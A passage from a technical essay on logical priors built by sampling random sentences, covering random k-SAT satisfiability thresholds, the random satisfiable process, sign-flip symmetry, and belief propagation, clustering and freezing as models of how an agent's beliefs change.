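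If the most common atom accounts for a fixed share of the sum of the squared weights, the transition is gradual, because four clauses on the two or three most common atoms can be enough to cause a contradiction. For weights that fall as i^(−s), with s between 1/2 and 1, such a contradiction appears after on the order of n^(2(1−s)) draws.

*Satisfiability Threshold for Power Law Random 2-SAT in Configuration Model* (2019) studies a variant that fixes in advance how often each atom occurs. *On the satisfiability of random 3-SAT formulas with k-wise independent clauses* (2024) argues that the non-uniform model ignores that certain atoms tend to appear together. This limitation is serious for industrial formulas but less so for Demski's grammar, which chooses each symbol independently. It could matter more for samplers that draw programs, since a program can print many sentences about the same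 few atoms.

### Contradictions in an infinite language

With Demski's weights, the time of the first contradiction does not grow with the number of atoms. In the example grammar, a given one-digit atom comes up once in 242 draws on average, and its negation once in 968. If the two come up independently, the probability that both have appeared after m draws is

(1 − exp(−m/242)) × (1 − exp(−m/968)).

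With all the one-digit atoms and the longer ones taken together, there is about a 50% chance by draw 141 that two literals contradict each other. This holds even with infinitely many atoms, and the other sentences in the pool can only make the first rejection happen earlier.

Without literals the wait is much longer, but it still has a fixed limit. If the sampler draws only 3-clauses, all three atoms have one-digit numbers about once in 2,500 draws. Sixty such clauses on ten atoms have on average

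2^10 × (7/8)^60 ≈ 0.34

satisfying worlds, so they are more likely than not to be contradictory. A contradiction is therefore likely within about 150,000 draws. A sampler that treats all atoms equally takes longer than this once there are more than about 35,000 atoms.

The table compares samplers with a million atoms. All except the last choose atoms with equal probability unless it gives other weights.

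| Sampler | First contradiction | Transition |
|---|---|---|
| 3-clauses | about 4.27 million draws (predicted) | sharp |
| 60% 2-clauses, 40% 3-clauses | about 1.67 million | sharp |
| 2-clauses | about 1 million | sharp |
| 2-clauses, weights i^(−1/2) | about 290,000 | sharp |
| 2-clauses, weights i^(−2/3) | of order 10,000 | gradual |
| 10% literals, 90% 3-clauses | about 18,000 | gradual |
| Example grammar with Demski's symbol weights | even odds by draw 141 | gradual |

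A sharp transition requires that literals be very rare and that no small group of atoms be too common. A designer can arrange this for any finite number of atoms, but only by making the weights more equal as atoms are added. In a language with infinitely many atoms, the weights must add up to 1, so some atoms have a fixed positive probability. If the sampler can draw both such an atom and its negation, the number of draws before the first rejection has one fixed distribution, which can't sharpen because the number of atoms doesn't grow. Demski's prior therefore has no satisfiability threshold of its own, although a sampler restricted to a large finite pool of equally weighted clauses does.

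## What rejecting contradictions leaves behind

The thresholds describe the sampler up to its first rejection. After that, the sampler keeps drawing formulas and removing worlds until one is left. The prior depends on which world remains. If an agent stops the sampler early, its prior also depends on how the set of remaining worlds shrinks.

### The random satisfiable process

Krivelevich, Sudakov and Vilenchik (2008), in *On the random satisfiable process*, go through all k-clauses on n atoms in random order and keep each clause that leaves the formula satisfiable. This is Demski's sampler restricted to equally weighted k-clauses. The sampler can draw the same clause twice, but repeats don't change the result, because a clause that was kept or rejected once would be kept or rejected again. *Random k-SAT and the Power of Two Choices* (2012) points out a closely related process, which draws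 several random clauses at each step and takes the first unless it creates a contradiction.

At the end of the process, some world w still satisfies the formula, so the filter has accepted every clause that is true in w and rejected every clause that is false in it. The final formula therefore has exactly 2^k − 1 clauses for each choice of k atoms, and w is the only world that satisfies it. With 1,000 atoms, the sampler keeps 1,163,169,000 of the 1,329,336,000 possible 3-clauses.

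The beginning is simple too, since the filter almost never acts below the threshold. Few atoms are frozen there. Gamarnik's bound allows only about n^(1/k) frozen atoms per stage on average, and a frozen atom stays frozen as long as the clauses are consistent. If a positive share of atoms were frozen at some density below the threshold, they would stay frozen through all the later stages up to the threshold and violate the bound.

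Far above the threshold, Krivelevich and colleagues prove that the picture is reversed. When the number of draws m is at least a large constant times n, almost surely:

- all but a share e^(−Ω(m/n)) of the atoms are frozen, meaning that the share of free atoms falls at least exponentially with the density;
- the free atoms form separate groups of at most about log n atoms, with no clause linking one group to another;
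- all the satisfying worlds lie in one cluster.

Even if only 100 of a million atoms are free, the cluster may contain up to 2^100 worlds. Once the density reaches a constant times log n, only one world remains.

The paper does not calculate the constant in the first result, but suggests that it is something like 100 × 2^k. For 3-clauses, that is 800 draws per atom, nearly 200 times the predicted threshold.

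### Why two distant worlds cannot both survive

If two worlds differ on a share α of the atoms and the sampler draws a clause that is true in one and false in the other, at most one of the two worlds remains after the filter has checked the clause. If the filter accepts the clause, it excludes the world where the clause is false. If the filter rejects it, the clause was false in every remaining world, so the world where it is true had already been excluded.

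Both worlds can therefore survive only if no such clause comes up. A random k-clause is false in a given world with probability 2^(−k). It is then true in the other world if it contains at least one atom on which they differ, which has probability about 1 − (1 − α)^k. Counting both directions, a draw separates the two worlds with probability

2^(1−k) × (1 − (1 − α)^k).

For 3-clauses and worlds that differ on half the atoms, this is 1/4 × 7/8 = 7/32. There are fewer than 4^n pairs of worlds, so after m draws the average number of surviving pairs at this distance is at most 4^n × (25/32)^m. This average shrinks to zero when the density m/n is above 5.62. Repeating the calculation with the number of pairs at each distance gives the other rows of the table.

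| Draws per atom (3-clauses) | Remaining worlds differ on at most |
|---|---|
| 5.7 | 50% of atoms |
| 6.3 | 40% |
| 7.3 | 30% |
| 9.2 | 20% |
| 14.6 | 10% |
| 24.6 | 5% |

Krivelevich and colleagues use the same argument but count only some of the separating clauses. They bound the share of atoms by 40 divided by the density, and they need this bound only at very high densities.

Counting pairs does not work for worlds that are very close. If two worlds differ on a single atom, a random 3-clause separates them with probability only 3/(4n), and there are n × 2^(n−1) such pairs. The argument that most atoms are frozen instead uses the clauses that hold each atom in place.

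An atom supports a clause in a given world if its literal is the only true one in that clause. Let Z be a set of atoms that, in one surviving world, each support at least t clauses whose other atoms are also in Z. Suppose a second surviving world differs from the first on a set U of atoms in Z. Changing an atom in U makes the only true literal in each of these supported clauses false, so each clause must contain another atom of U to remain true. At least t|U| clauses therefore contain two or more atoms of U.

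But U is small, because all surviving worlds are close to each other. Random clauses almost never concentrate so densely on a small set of atoms, and the filter only removes clauses, so it cannot create such a concentration. U must therefore be empty, and every atom in Z is frozen. The rest of the proof shows that Z can include nearly all the atoms.

The last free atoms are easier to analyze. If all other atoms are frozen, a 3-clause settles a free atom when it contains that atom and its other two literals are false. Each draw does this with probability 3/(4n), so after d more draws per atom, the atom is still free with probability e^(−3d/4). The expected number of free atoms falls below one when d passes (4/3) ln n, which is about 9 for 1,000 atoms and 18 for a million. This rough estimate explains both the exponential decay and the log n.

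The surviving world can also eventually be inferred from the kept clauses. Once nearly all atoms are frozen, the filter rejects about one 3-clause in eight, and 4/7 of the literals in the clauses it then accepts are true in the remaining worlds. Setting each atom to its most common sign in the kept clauses gives the right value for all but an exponentially small share of atoms. Krivelevich and colleagues build on this to find a satisfying world in polynomial time at these densities, although the general problem is NP-complete.

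### Just above the threshold

The theorem about frozen atoms applies only at densities far above the threshold, but counting rejections gives some information about the densities in between. Every remaining world satisfies all the kept clauses and violates all the rejected ones. So if every world violates many of the clauses drawn, the filter must have rejected many.

At a density of 10, the average number of worlds that violate at most a share x of the 3-clauses drawn, for x below 1/8, is roughly

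2^n × exp(−10n × D(x)), where D(x) = x ln(8x) + (1 − x) ln(8(1 − x)/7).

This goes to zero for x below 0.0227. Almost surely, every world violates at least 2.2% of the clauses, so the filter has rejected at least about 0.22n of them. Random 3-clauses are almost surely consistent below density 3.52, so the rejections all came after that point. The average rejection rate over the remaining 6.48n draws was therefore at least about 3.5%.

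The rejection probability (f/2n)³ never falls, because frozen atoms stay frozen. It must therefore be at least 3.5% at the end, which means at least about 65% of the atoms are frozen. At density 20, the same calculation gives a lower bound of 77%. Both bounds apply long before 800 draws per atom.

Vorobyev's bound lets the argument apply closer to the threshold, at density 4.268, which is within 0.001 of the predicted value. At this density even the best world violates a positive share of the random 3-clauses, so the filter has already made a number of rejections proportional to n. This requires a positive share of the atoms to be frozen. The frozen share therefore rises from almost nothing below the threshold to a positive constant by 4.268. It is not known how large the share is at that point, or whether the remaining worlds already form a single cluster.

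Long clauses leave a much narrower gap. For 10-clauses, the count of pairs shows that no two remaining worlds differ on more than about 15% of the atoms at density 715, and the threshold is at least 704.94. Just below the threshold the worlds are much more spread out. Feige, Flaxman and Vilenchik (2009), in *On the diameter of the set of satisfying assignments*, cite a result that at density (1 − δ) × 2^k ln 2, for large k, some two satisfying worlds differ on at least a share

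1/2 − (5/6)√δ − 2/k

of the atoms. With long enough clauses, then, a small relative increase in density brings the largest difference down from nearly half the atoms to a small share.

### Rejecting one clause or the whole formula

Another way to remove contradictions is to draw m clauses at once and start again if they are inconsistent. This gives a uniform draw from the satisfiable formulas with m clauses. It resembles Fallenstein's scheme of tossing all the coins again after a contradiction, but it is infeasible above the threshold. At density 10 with 1,000 atoms, a set of random 3-clauses is consistent with probability at most about 10^(−279).

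*Why almost all satisfiable k-CNF formulas are easy* (Coja-Oghlan, Krivelevich and Vilenchik, 2007) proves that at high constant densities these formulas look much like those from the random satisfiable process. Nearly all atoms are frozen, the satisfying worlds form one cluster, and the free atoms fall into small groups.

Feige and colleagues come closer to the threshold. For k of at least 20 and density at least (1 + 0.99^k) × 2^k ln 2, any two satisfying worlds of almost every satisfiable formula differ on at most a fraction 50k × 2^(−k) of the atoms. For 20-clauses, that is about 0.1% at a density 1.8 times the first-moment bound. Their constants are useless for short clauses, but they estimate numerically that the difference for 3-clauses is below 20% at density 7.625, where the pair count for the sampler gives 28%.

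They believe a version of the theorem holds down to 2^k ln 2 plus a constant multiple of k. Below that, their method fails because the average number of satisfying worlds that differ from a fixed satisfying one on about half the variables becomes exponentially large, even when there are typically none.

The uniform draw is harder to analyse in one respect. Each clause the sampler adds can only remove worlds, so the largest difference between the remaining worlds never increases. In a uniform draw, adding clauses also makes more formulas contradictory, and these are excluded. The excluded formulas are those that had the fewest worlds to lose, so the typical spread of worlds in the remaining formulas could in principle increase.

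The two methods also leave different numbers of free atoms. Suppose all atoms but x are frozen. Clauses that force x to be true and clauses that force it to be false both arrive at random, with an average of λ of each kind. In the sampler, whichever kind comes first settles x, and the filter rejects all clauses of the other kind. The atom stays free only if neither kind appears, which has probability

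e^(−λ) × e^(−λ) = e^(−2λ).

In the uniform draw, formulas with both kinds are contradictory and drop out. The probability that at most one kind appears is 2e^(−λ) − e^(−2λ), so x is free with probability

e^(−2λ) / (2e^(−λ) − e^(−2λ)) = 1/(2e^λ − 1).

In *Can rare SAT formulas be easily recognized?*, Altarelli, Monasson and Zamponi derive this second formula with methods from statistical physics. They find that λ is close to 3/7 of the density for 3-clauses at high densities. At density 7, λ is about 3 and the second formula gives 2.6% free atoms. A sampler that keeps 7n clauses out of 8n draws also has λ = 3, but x is free with probability only 0.25%. Discarding whole formulas leaves more free atoms because the atom was forced in the discarded formulas.

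Krivelevich and colleagues note that the order of the clauses also matters in their process, though not in the uniform draw. The sampler's first 3.5n clauses form an ordinary random formula with balanced signs, whatever the filter does later. In a uniformly drawn satisfiable formula of density 100, the signs in the first 3.5n clauses are as lopsided as in the rest, much as in a planted formula. The sampler draws its early clauses without any constraint, and those clauses then limit which assignments can survive.

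### Every world is equally likely

So far the filter has affected how many worlds remain at each stage. Under sign-flip symmetry, it cannot also favour some worlds over others, such as those with many neighbours or in large clusters.

Flipping a set of atoms replaces each atom in the set with its negation, in both sentences and worlds. Suppose that no flip changes the total weight of the sentences with a given meaning, and that for any two worlds the pool contains a sentence that is true in one and false in the other. Then a sampler that draws forever reaches each of the 2^n worlds with probability 2^(−n).

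1. Take any two worlds w and v, and let A be the set of atoms on which they differ. Flipping A turns w into v.
2. A sentence S is true in a world u exactly when the flipped sentence is true in the flipped world. So a set of sentences is consistent exactly when the flipped set is consistent.
3. Take a sequence of draws and flip every sentence in it. By step 2, the filter keeps a flipped sentence exactly when it kept the original one.
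4. If the original run ends in w, the flipped run therefore ends in v.
5. The draws are independent and flipping preserves their weights, so the flipped runs have the same distribution as the original ones. Hence w and v have the same probability. There are 2^n worlds, and their probabilities add up to 1.

The proof does not depend on clause length or on how often each atom occurs, so two-literal clauses, 3-clauses, mixtures of clauses and literals, and random and/or trees all give the same finished prior. Clauses whose atoms follow Demski's symbol weights also give this prior, provided that each atom is as likely to occur with a negation as without one. With infinitely many atoms, the same argument gives each of the 2^m truth assignments to any m atoms probability 2^(−m), so the prior is the same as tossing a fair coin for every atom.

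This removes the preference for simple sentences, which was the reason for drawing sentences. The earlier lower bound, P(S) ≥ G(S), still holds. A conjunction of ten atoms has 1,024 sign variants with equal weight. No two of them can be true together, so each has a weight of at most 1/1,024, and the finished prior also assigns each a probability of 1/1,024.

The satisfiability threshold does not affect this prior, only how quickly the sampler settles the atoms and which draws settle them. If a sampler with 1,000 atoms draws only literals, an atom remains open after 3,500 draws with probability e^(−3.5), so about 970 atoms already have their final values, each from a single draw. If it draws only 3-clauses instead, then for large n almost every atom can still take either value at that point, even though the clauses have reduced the average number of worlds from 2^1000 to about 2^326. Most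 of the atoms then settle around or after the threshold, through the combined effect of thousands of clauses.

Stopping early also introduces no bias if the designer then picks uniformly among the remaining worlds. The flips preserve that rule too, so all worlds remain equally likely before the first draw. But an agent that sees the kept sentences has very different information in the two cases.

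### A pool with some clauses missing

The five-sentence pool of p, ¬p, q, ¬q and p ∨ q lacks the symmetry, and its worlds have probabilities 30/120, 37/120, 37/120 and 16/120. Adding the three other 2-clauses with the same weight restores the symmetry. The table gives the probability of each final world after each possible first clause.

| First sentence | Both true | Only p | Only q | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
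| p ∨ q | 4/14 | 5/14 | 5/14 | 0 |
| p ∨ ¬q | 5/14 | 4/14 | 0 | 5/14 |
| ¬p ∨ q | 5/14 | 0 | 4/14 | 5/14 |
| ¬p ∨ ¬q | 0 | 5/14 | 5/14 | 4/14 |
| Average | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Each clause still biases the run towards certain worlds. After p ∨ q, for example, the worlds with exactly one true atom are more likely than the world with two. These biases cancel only when the pool contains all four clauses with equal weight.

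Adding only ¬p ∨ ¬q to the five sentences gives p and q probability 1/2 each, because swapping both atoms with their negations now leaves the pool unchanged. But the worlds still have unequal probabilities. If the first sentence is p, for example, either ¬q or ¬p ∨ ¬q then leads to "only p", while just q leads to "both". Averaging over the six possible first sentences gives 11/30 to each world with exactly one true atom and 2/15 to each of the others. The agent therefore assigns probability 11/15 to p and q having opposite values, even though nothing about them suggests it. A designer who checks only the probabilities of single atoms would miss this bias.

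### When negation costs a symbol

Suppose each extra symbol halves a formula's weight and the pool contains only p and ¬p. Then p is twice as likely as ¬p to be drawn first, and whichever is drawn first rules out the other, so p has probability 2/3. With ten atoms and their negations in the pool, the draws for different atoms do not affect each other, so the world where all ten are true is 2^10 = 1,024 times as likely as the one where all are false. The example grammar used earlier for Demski's sampler produces an atom four times as often as its negation, so its literals alone would give each atom a probability of 4/5.

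Clauses pass on the same bias. Take all four 2-clauses on p and q, and let each literal be unnegated with probability 2/3. Each clause excludes exactly one world, so the world that survives is the one excluded by the last of the four clauses to come up. The clause that excludes "both true" is ¬p ∨ ¬q, which has weight 1/9 and comes last with probability 32/63. The world "only p" survives with probability 269/1,260, so the total probability of p is 101/140, or about 0.72, compared with the 2/3 that literals alone would give.

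With more atoms, the imbalance also raises the clause density at which contradictions appear. According to *Biased random k-SAT* (2019), if each literal is plain with probability p, random 2-clauses are almost surely consistent as long as 4p(1 − p) times the density is below 1. For p = 2/3 this allows a density of up to 1.125, compared with 1 for balanced signs. A chain of forced atoms requires the same atom to occur with opposite signs, which two occurrences do with probability 2p(1 − p). This probability is largest when the signs are balanced. If p = 1, no contradiction arises and the sampler keeps every clause. The 2-clauses alone then never rule out all but one world, because they are all true when every atom is true and also in the n worlds where exactly one atom is false.

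Hahn's assumption that a sentence and its negation have the same weight makes p and ¬p equally common, but it does not give full sign-flip symmetry. Adding ¬(p ∨ q) to the five-sentence pool gives every sentence a negation of equal weight. The new sentence leads to "neither" when it comes up first, and it offsets the effect of p ∨ q when ¬p or ¬q comes up first. The probabilities are now 10/48 that p and q are both true, 11/48 that only p is, 11/48 that only q is, and 16/48 that neither is. The probability of p falls from 0.56 to 21/48, or about 0.44, so the bias is now against p. The pool still lacks sign-flip symmetry because flipping p in p ∨ q gives ¬p ∨ q, which is not in the pool.

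### When flips cannot reach every world

In the proof, the designer can flip each atom separately. This fails when many facts share a predicate and the grammar can also make claims about all of them at once. Suppose P is a property that objects a and b may have. Flipping only the fact "a is P" turns "everything is P" into "b is P and a is not", which most grammars produce less often. Only swapping P with its negation for every object at once is sure to preserve the weights, and that swap maps each world to just one other.

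Suppose the pool for these two objects contains the four literals plus "everything is P" and "nothing is P", all with equal weight. If "a is P" is drawn first, two sentences can then make b P, and only one can make it not P. Each of the two worlds where the objects are alike has probability 7/18, and each of the two mixed worlds has 1/9. Swapping the objects or negating P everywhere leaves the pool unchanged, but neither operation turns a mixed world into one where the objects are alike.

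The same thing happens in a sampler without negation. Krivelevich and colleagues consider a process that draws pairs of vertices in random order and requires each pair to have different colours, unless this would make the graph impossible to colour with k colours. Renaming the vertices preserves the weights but cannot turn a colouring with equal-sized groups into one with unequal groups.

Four vertices and two colours are enough to show the effect. The second pair drawn has no vertex in common with the first with probability 1/5, and the final split is then two and two. Otherwise the two pairs share a vertex, and the fourth vertex joins it on the same side with probability 2/3, which again gives two and two. The total probability of an even split is

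1/5 + 4/5 × 2/3 = 11/15.

Each of the three even splits has probability 11/45, and each of the four splits of one and three has probability 3/45. For larger graphs, Krivelevich and colleagues expect the final groups to be nearly equal in size, but they could not determine how many pairs the process typically keeps. The clause process keeps the same number of clauses in every run, because flipping variables can turn any world into any other.

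## How the agent's beliefs move when it learns random facts

A sampler with sign-flip symmetry that runs forever gives every world the same probability, so we can study how an agent learns from this prior without running the sampler. Suppose the agent starts with equal belief in all 2^n worlds over n atoms and then learns some random clauses. Conditioning removes every world where any clause is false and leaves the rest equally likely. The agent's probability for an atom p is then the share of the remaining worlds where p is true. These worlds are the solutions of a random formula, so results about such solutions describe the agent's beliefs.

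### The information in one clause

Seven of the eight worlds over x, y and z satisfy the clause x ∨ y ∨ z, and x is true in four of them. Learning the clause therefore raises the probability of x from 1/2 to 4/7, and does the same for y and z. The clause also makes the atoms slightly dependent. If the agent next learns the value of x, the probability of y falls back to 1/2 if x is true and rises to 2/3 if x is false.

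One bit of information halves the number of possible worlds. The clause removes an eighth of them, so it carries log₂(8/7), or about 0.19 bits.

Later clauses can remove more or less than an eighth of the remaining worlds. For any three atoms, there are eight possible clauses, and each remaining world is excluded by exactly one of them. If q_i is the share that clause i excludes, the eight shares add up to 1, so a blindly drawn clause excludes 1/8 on average. Learning clause i gives −log₂(1 − q_i) bits of information. This is a convex function of q_i, so the average information is at least log₂(8/7) bits, with equality only if all eight combinations of truth values are equally likely.

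For example, suppose x, y and z are independent and each has probability 0.9. The clause ¬x ∨ ¬y ∨ ¬z would remove 73% of the worlds and carry 1.9 bits, while the other seven clauses on these variables carry at most 0.12 bits each. The average over all eight is 0.29 bits. Blind clauses become more informative on average as the agent's beliefs sharpen, mostly because a few of them go against those beliefs. This also explains why a typical random formula has fewer satisfying worlds than the average count suggests.

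### Belief propagation

With many atoms, the agent cannot list the satisfying worlds, but it can use belief propagation to estimate the probability of each atom from the clauses around it.

Take the clause x ∨ y, and let r be the probability that y would be true if this clause were removed. The clause keeps every world where x is true, but only a share r of the worlds where x is false. It therefore multiplies the odds that x is false by r. If x occurs in several clauses, their effects multiply:

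P(x) = s₁ × … × s_b / (s₁ × … × s_b + r₁ × … × r_a).

There is one r for each clause that contains x and one s for each clause that contains ¬x. Each is the probability that the clause's other literal would be true if that clause were removed. For longer clauses, it is the probability that at least one of the other literals would be true. The method starts with all these probabilities at 1/2 and updates them repeatedly.

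If we remove the first clause from (x ∨ y) ∧ (¬y ∨ z), y has probability 1/3, because y requires z to be true and ¬y does not. Restoring the clause gives x probability 1/(1 + 1/3) = 3/4. This is exact, because x is true in three of the formula's four satisfying worlds.

The same quantities give the number of satisfying worlds. For each atom, we add the two products in the denominator above. For each clause, we take the probability that at least one of its literals would be true without it. With two-literal clauses, the number of worlds is the product over atoms divided by the product over clauses:

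(4/3 × 1 × 4/3) / (2/3 × 2/3) = 4.

Belief propagation is exact when the clauses form a tree, meaning that no chain of clauses leads from an atom back to itself. Large random formulas contain loops, but most atoms lie on no short ones. Achlioptas, Coja-Oghlan and colleagues (2021) proved in *The number of satisfying assignments of random 2-SAT formulas* that for random 2-clauses at any density below the threshold of 1, belief propagation's estimates still approach the correct probabilities as n grows, for all but a vanishing share of the atoms. Computing these probabilities exactly for an arbitrary 2-clause formula is #P-hard, at least as hard as a large class of counting problems that researchers believe to be intractable.

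The theorem also covers an agent that learns the values of all atoms far from an atom p, where distance is the number of clauses that one must cross. The probability of p hardly changes, even if those values are the most influential ones that the clauses allow. To prove this, Achlioptas and colleagues construct the distant values that make p most probable and those that make it least probable, then show that the gap between the two probabilities shrinks with distance. It follows that almost any two atoms are nearly independent.

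Many of the agent's beliefs barely change. At density 1/2, about 37% of the atoms occur in no clause and keep probability 1/2. Another 14% belong to a clause whose two atoms occur nowhere else, so their probability becomes 1/3 or 2/3.

At density 0.6, the typical number of satisfying worlds is about e^(0.515n), which leaves the agent 0.74 bits of uncertainty per atom. The best earlier lower bound on this uncertainty was 0.10 bits per atom. Each clause has therefore removed about 0.43 bits on average, slightly more than the log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits that a single 2-clause removes. Chatterjee (2025), in *Partition function estimation and phase transitions on random satisfiability problems*, describes a central limit theorem for the logarithm of the number of satisfying worlds, which varies by an amount of order √n between random formulas. With a million atoms, the agent's remaining uncertainty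 is several hundred thousand bits and varies on a scale of about a thousand bits.

### Counting worlds for longer clauses

For clauses of three or more literals, similar results cover only low densities. *The random k-SAT Gibbs uniqueness threshold revisited* (Chatterjee, Coja-Oghlan and colleagues, 2025) proves that belief propagation gives the correct typical number of satisfying worlds, to leading exponential order, at every density below the uniqueness threshold. Below this threshold, no set of distant facts can appreciably change the probability of a typical atom.

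Nobody knows the exact uniqueness threshold for any k of at least 3. If d is the average number of clauses that contain an atom (k times the density), Chatterjee and colleagues show that uniqueness holds whenever

(d(k − 1)/2) × (1 − e^(−d/2)/2)^(k−2) < 1.

For 3-clauses this covers densities up to 0.448. Montanari and Shah had earlier shown that uniqueness fails above 1.637. The corresponding bounds for 4-clauses are 0.311 and 1.545. Previously, mathematicians could count the satisfying worlds of 3-clauses precisely only below density 1/6, where the clauses form small separate groups.

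The failure of uniqueness means only that some possible set of distant facts would change the probability of p. Such a set may be so unlikely that the agent almost never encounters it, so the failure matters less to the agent than it may seem.

### Distant facts that matter together, and facts that matter alone

Two small examples show what happens at higher densities. First, suppose four 3-clauses exclude the worlds in which an odd number of p, q and r are true, leaving four worlds. Each atom has probability 1/2, and learning the truth value of one atom doesn't change the probability of either of the others. But learning the values of any two atoms determines the third.

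Suppose the agent learns ¬p ∨ q, ¬q ∨ r and ¬r ∨ p instead. These clauses are all true exactly when p, q and r are all true or all false. Each atom again has probability 1/2, but learning the truth value of any one determines the other two.

Something like the first example happens on a large scale at the clustering transition, and something like the second at condensation. In *Gibbs states and the set of solutions of random constraint satisfaction problems*, Krzakala, Montanari and colleagues define both transitions by how facts depend on one another. Clustering begins when learning the values of all atoms far from p, taken from a typical satisfying world, changes the probability of p. Condensation begins when a fixed number of randomly chosen atoms are no longer nearly independent.

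The two definitions correspond to a change in the set of satisfying worlds. Between the transitions, physicists expect the worlds to form exponentially many clusters, each with a tiny share of the total. After condensation, a few clusters contain most of the worlds.

If there are 2^(cn) clusters of equal size, the agent needs cn bits to identify the right one. Learning the value of an atom gives at most one bit on average, so the agent must learn a number of atoms proportional to n. But if only a few clusters matter, a few atoms can be enough to identify the right one, and learning them can change the agent's beliefs about atoms throughout the formula.

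For long clauses, Krzakala and colleagues give approximate formulas for the number and size of the clusters. With 1,000 atoms and 10-clauses at density 512, the formulas yield about 2^272 clusters of roughly 2^7 worlds each. An agent would need about 272 bits to find the right cluster, but only about 7 more to find the right world in it.

| Transition | What changes for the agent | 3-clauses | 4-clauses |
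|---|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness ends | some possible set of distant facts can change p | 0.45 to 1.64 | 0.31 to 1.54 |
| Clustering | typical distant facts together change p | 3.86 | 9.38 |
| Condensation | a few facts can change many beliefs | 3.86 | 9.55 |
| Freezing | many atoms are fixed within each important cluster | 4.254 | 9.88 |
| Contradiction | no world is left | 4.267 | 9.93 |

The first row gives proved bounds. The clustering, condensation and contradiction densities are predictions of the cavity method, and mathematicians have proved only that a fixed threshold for contradiction exists. The freezing values are numerical estimates.

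Most of the predictions come from Montanari, Ricci-Tersenghi and Semerjian (*Clusters of solutions and replica symmetry breaking in random k-satisfiability*, 2008). They found that 3-clauses are a special case. The influence of distant atoms grows gradually from zero starting at density 3.86, and a few large clusters dominate from the start, so there is no stage with exponentially many important clusters. For 4-clauses, this influence appears suddenly at density 9.38, and condensation occurs at a higher density.

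Condensation happens shortly before the clauses become contradictory. The gap is about 0.38 clauses per atom for 4-clauses, and it is predicted to approach ln 2 − 1/2, or about 0.19, for very long clauses. So during most of the learning process, a few facts about randomly chosen atoms should have almost no effect on beliefs about other randomly chosen atoms.

In *One-step replica symmetry breaking of random regular NAE-SAT I*, Nam, Sly and Sohn (2020) proved condensation for related formulas, in which each clause requires its literals to be not all equal and every atom appears in the same number of clauses. They showed that, with a probability that stays above a positive constant, a bounded number of clusters contains most of the satisfying worlds. Two randomly chosen satisfying worlds then almost always differ by one of two typical amounts. *Exact reconstruction thresholds on hypertrees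 over a symmetric binary alphabet* (2026) determines the condensation threshold for random not-all-equal clauses under certain conditions.

### Where belief propagation stops working

In these proofs, condensation is the density at which belief propagation first gives the wrong number of satisfying worlds. Krzakala and colleagues argue that belief propagation's estimates for single atoms should also stay accurate up to this density, even after clustering, because the method depends on correlations among small numbers of atoms.

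They tested this on 4-clauses by using the estimates to construct a satisfying world. The procedure ran belief propagation, picked the atom whose estimate was furthest from 1/2, set it to true or false with the estimated probabilities, simplified the formula and repeated. With accurate estimates, it would always end in a satisfying world. It succeeded about 40% of the time at density 9.5, which is between clustering and condensation, and at a similar rate at density 9. It failed at 9.7, beyond condensation.

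The success rate barely changed across the transition, which is good evidence that clustering does not ruin the method. It is weaker evidence about the accuracy of individual estimates, because a run can succeed with slightly wrong probabilities and can fail after a single bad choice.

An agent could also estimate its beliefs from satisfying worlds it finds by search. *Fast Almost-Uniform Sampling of Random k-SAT Solutions* warns that a search algorithm may keep returning a small, atypical part of the solution space. Beliefs based on these worlds could be badly wrong even if each world satisfies every clause, so the agent needs a sampler that gives each part of the space its proper weight.

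### Frozen atoms and certainty

An atom can have one value throughout a cluster and the opposite value in another, so freezing within clusters does not make the agent certain. In the example where p, q and r are all equal, the two worlds can stand for two clusters. Every atom is fixed in each cluster, but the agent still gives every atom probability 1/2. The agent is certain about p only if p has the same value in every satisfying world, which is what we have meant by "frozen" so far.

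For 4-clauses, fixed atoms appear in the clusters that contain most of the worlds at the freezing density of 9.88. The 3-clause value is instead the density above which every satisfying world lies in a cluster with fixed atoms. *Exhaustive enumeration unveils clustering and freezing in random 3-SAT* (2008) estimates this density at 4.254 ± 0.009 by listing all the solutions of small formulas.

*Numerical Solution-Space Analysis of Satisfiability Problems* (2010) reports an independent check that used long random walks inside large clusters. At densities 4.20 and 4.25, the share of atoms that never changed value appeared to shrink to zero as the formulas grew. Direct enumeration in the same study found fixed atoms in every cluster near the threshold, probably because the formulas were too small. The estimate of 4.254 also relies on extrapolation from small formulas, so its third decimal place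 is not very reliable.

Atoms freeze to the same value across all clusters even later. Gamarnik's bound implies that almost none are frozen this way below the satisfiability threshold, so an agent that learns blindly drawn clauses remains uncertain about nearly every atom until just before the clauses contradict each other.

Exponentially many possible worlds remain until the threshold and then disappear together, so their number does not gradually fall to one either. Altarelli, Monasson and colleagues (2008) point out in *A review of the Statistical Mechanics approach to Random Optimization Problems* that a share e^(−kα) of the atoms occurs in no clause at density α. Each of these atoms doubles the number of worlds.

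### Changing one atom at a time

Another way to describe the agent's uncertainty is to ask how much of a satisfying world must change if one atom changes. Mézard, Mora and Zecchina, in *Clustering of solutions in the random satisfiability problem*, proved that well-separated clusters exist for k of at least 8. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Variable Connectivity in Random k-SAT*, give a much more detailed picture for all sufficiently long clauses. They write the density as

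(2^k/k) × (ln k + ln ln k + c)

and find several changes at values of c close to 1.

Up to c ≈ 0.871, an algorithm can almost always get from one random satisfying world to another by changing one atom at a time without violating a clause. The number of changes is proportional to n. At the same value of c, typical distant facts start to affect beliefs about p. Above that value, the values of all distant atoms predict a typical atom with an average error of order 1/(k ln k). Under a technical assumption, Krzakala and colleagues had predicted this transition at c = 1. Their values for short clauses come from a separate numerical calculation.

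From c ≈ 0.96 upwards, the satisfying worlds split into regions that each contain an exponentially small share of the total. Any path of single changes from one region to another passes through a world that violates a number of clauses proportional to n. An agent that estimates its beliefs by making small changes to one satisfying world would therefore reach only one region. The separation begins somewhere between 0.871 and 0.96, but the exact point is not known.

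Until c is slightly above 1, one can reverse any atom of a typical satisfying world without leaving its region by changing a number of atoms that grows only like ln n. Above that point, reversing most atoms requires changing at least δn atoms, for some constant δ > 0 that depends on k.

An agent that knows nearly all the atoms can therefore be certain of one it hasn't learned directly. Suppose reversing p in the true world requires changing at least δn atoms, and the agent has learned every atom except p and fewer than δn − 1 others. Every world it still considers possible differs from the true one on fewer than δn atoms, so p has its true value in all of them. Below the transition, the agent could still be unsure of p when only a few multiples of ln n atoms remain unknown.

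### Clauses that are true

If the agent learns randomly chosen true clauses, it learns a planted formula rather than an ordinary random one. Its clauses are all true in the same world, so they never contradict each other, whereas clauses drawn without regard to truth eventually do.

Planting makes a formula more likely in proportion to the number of worlds that satisfy it. Each of those worlds had the same chance of producing the formula, so the agent still considers them all equally likely.

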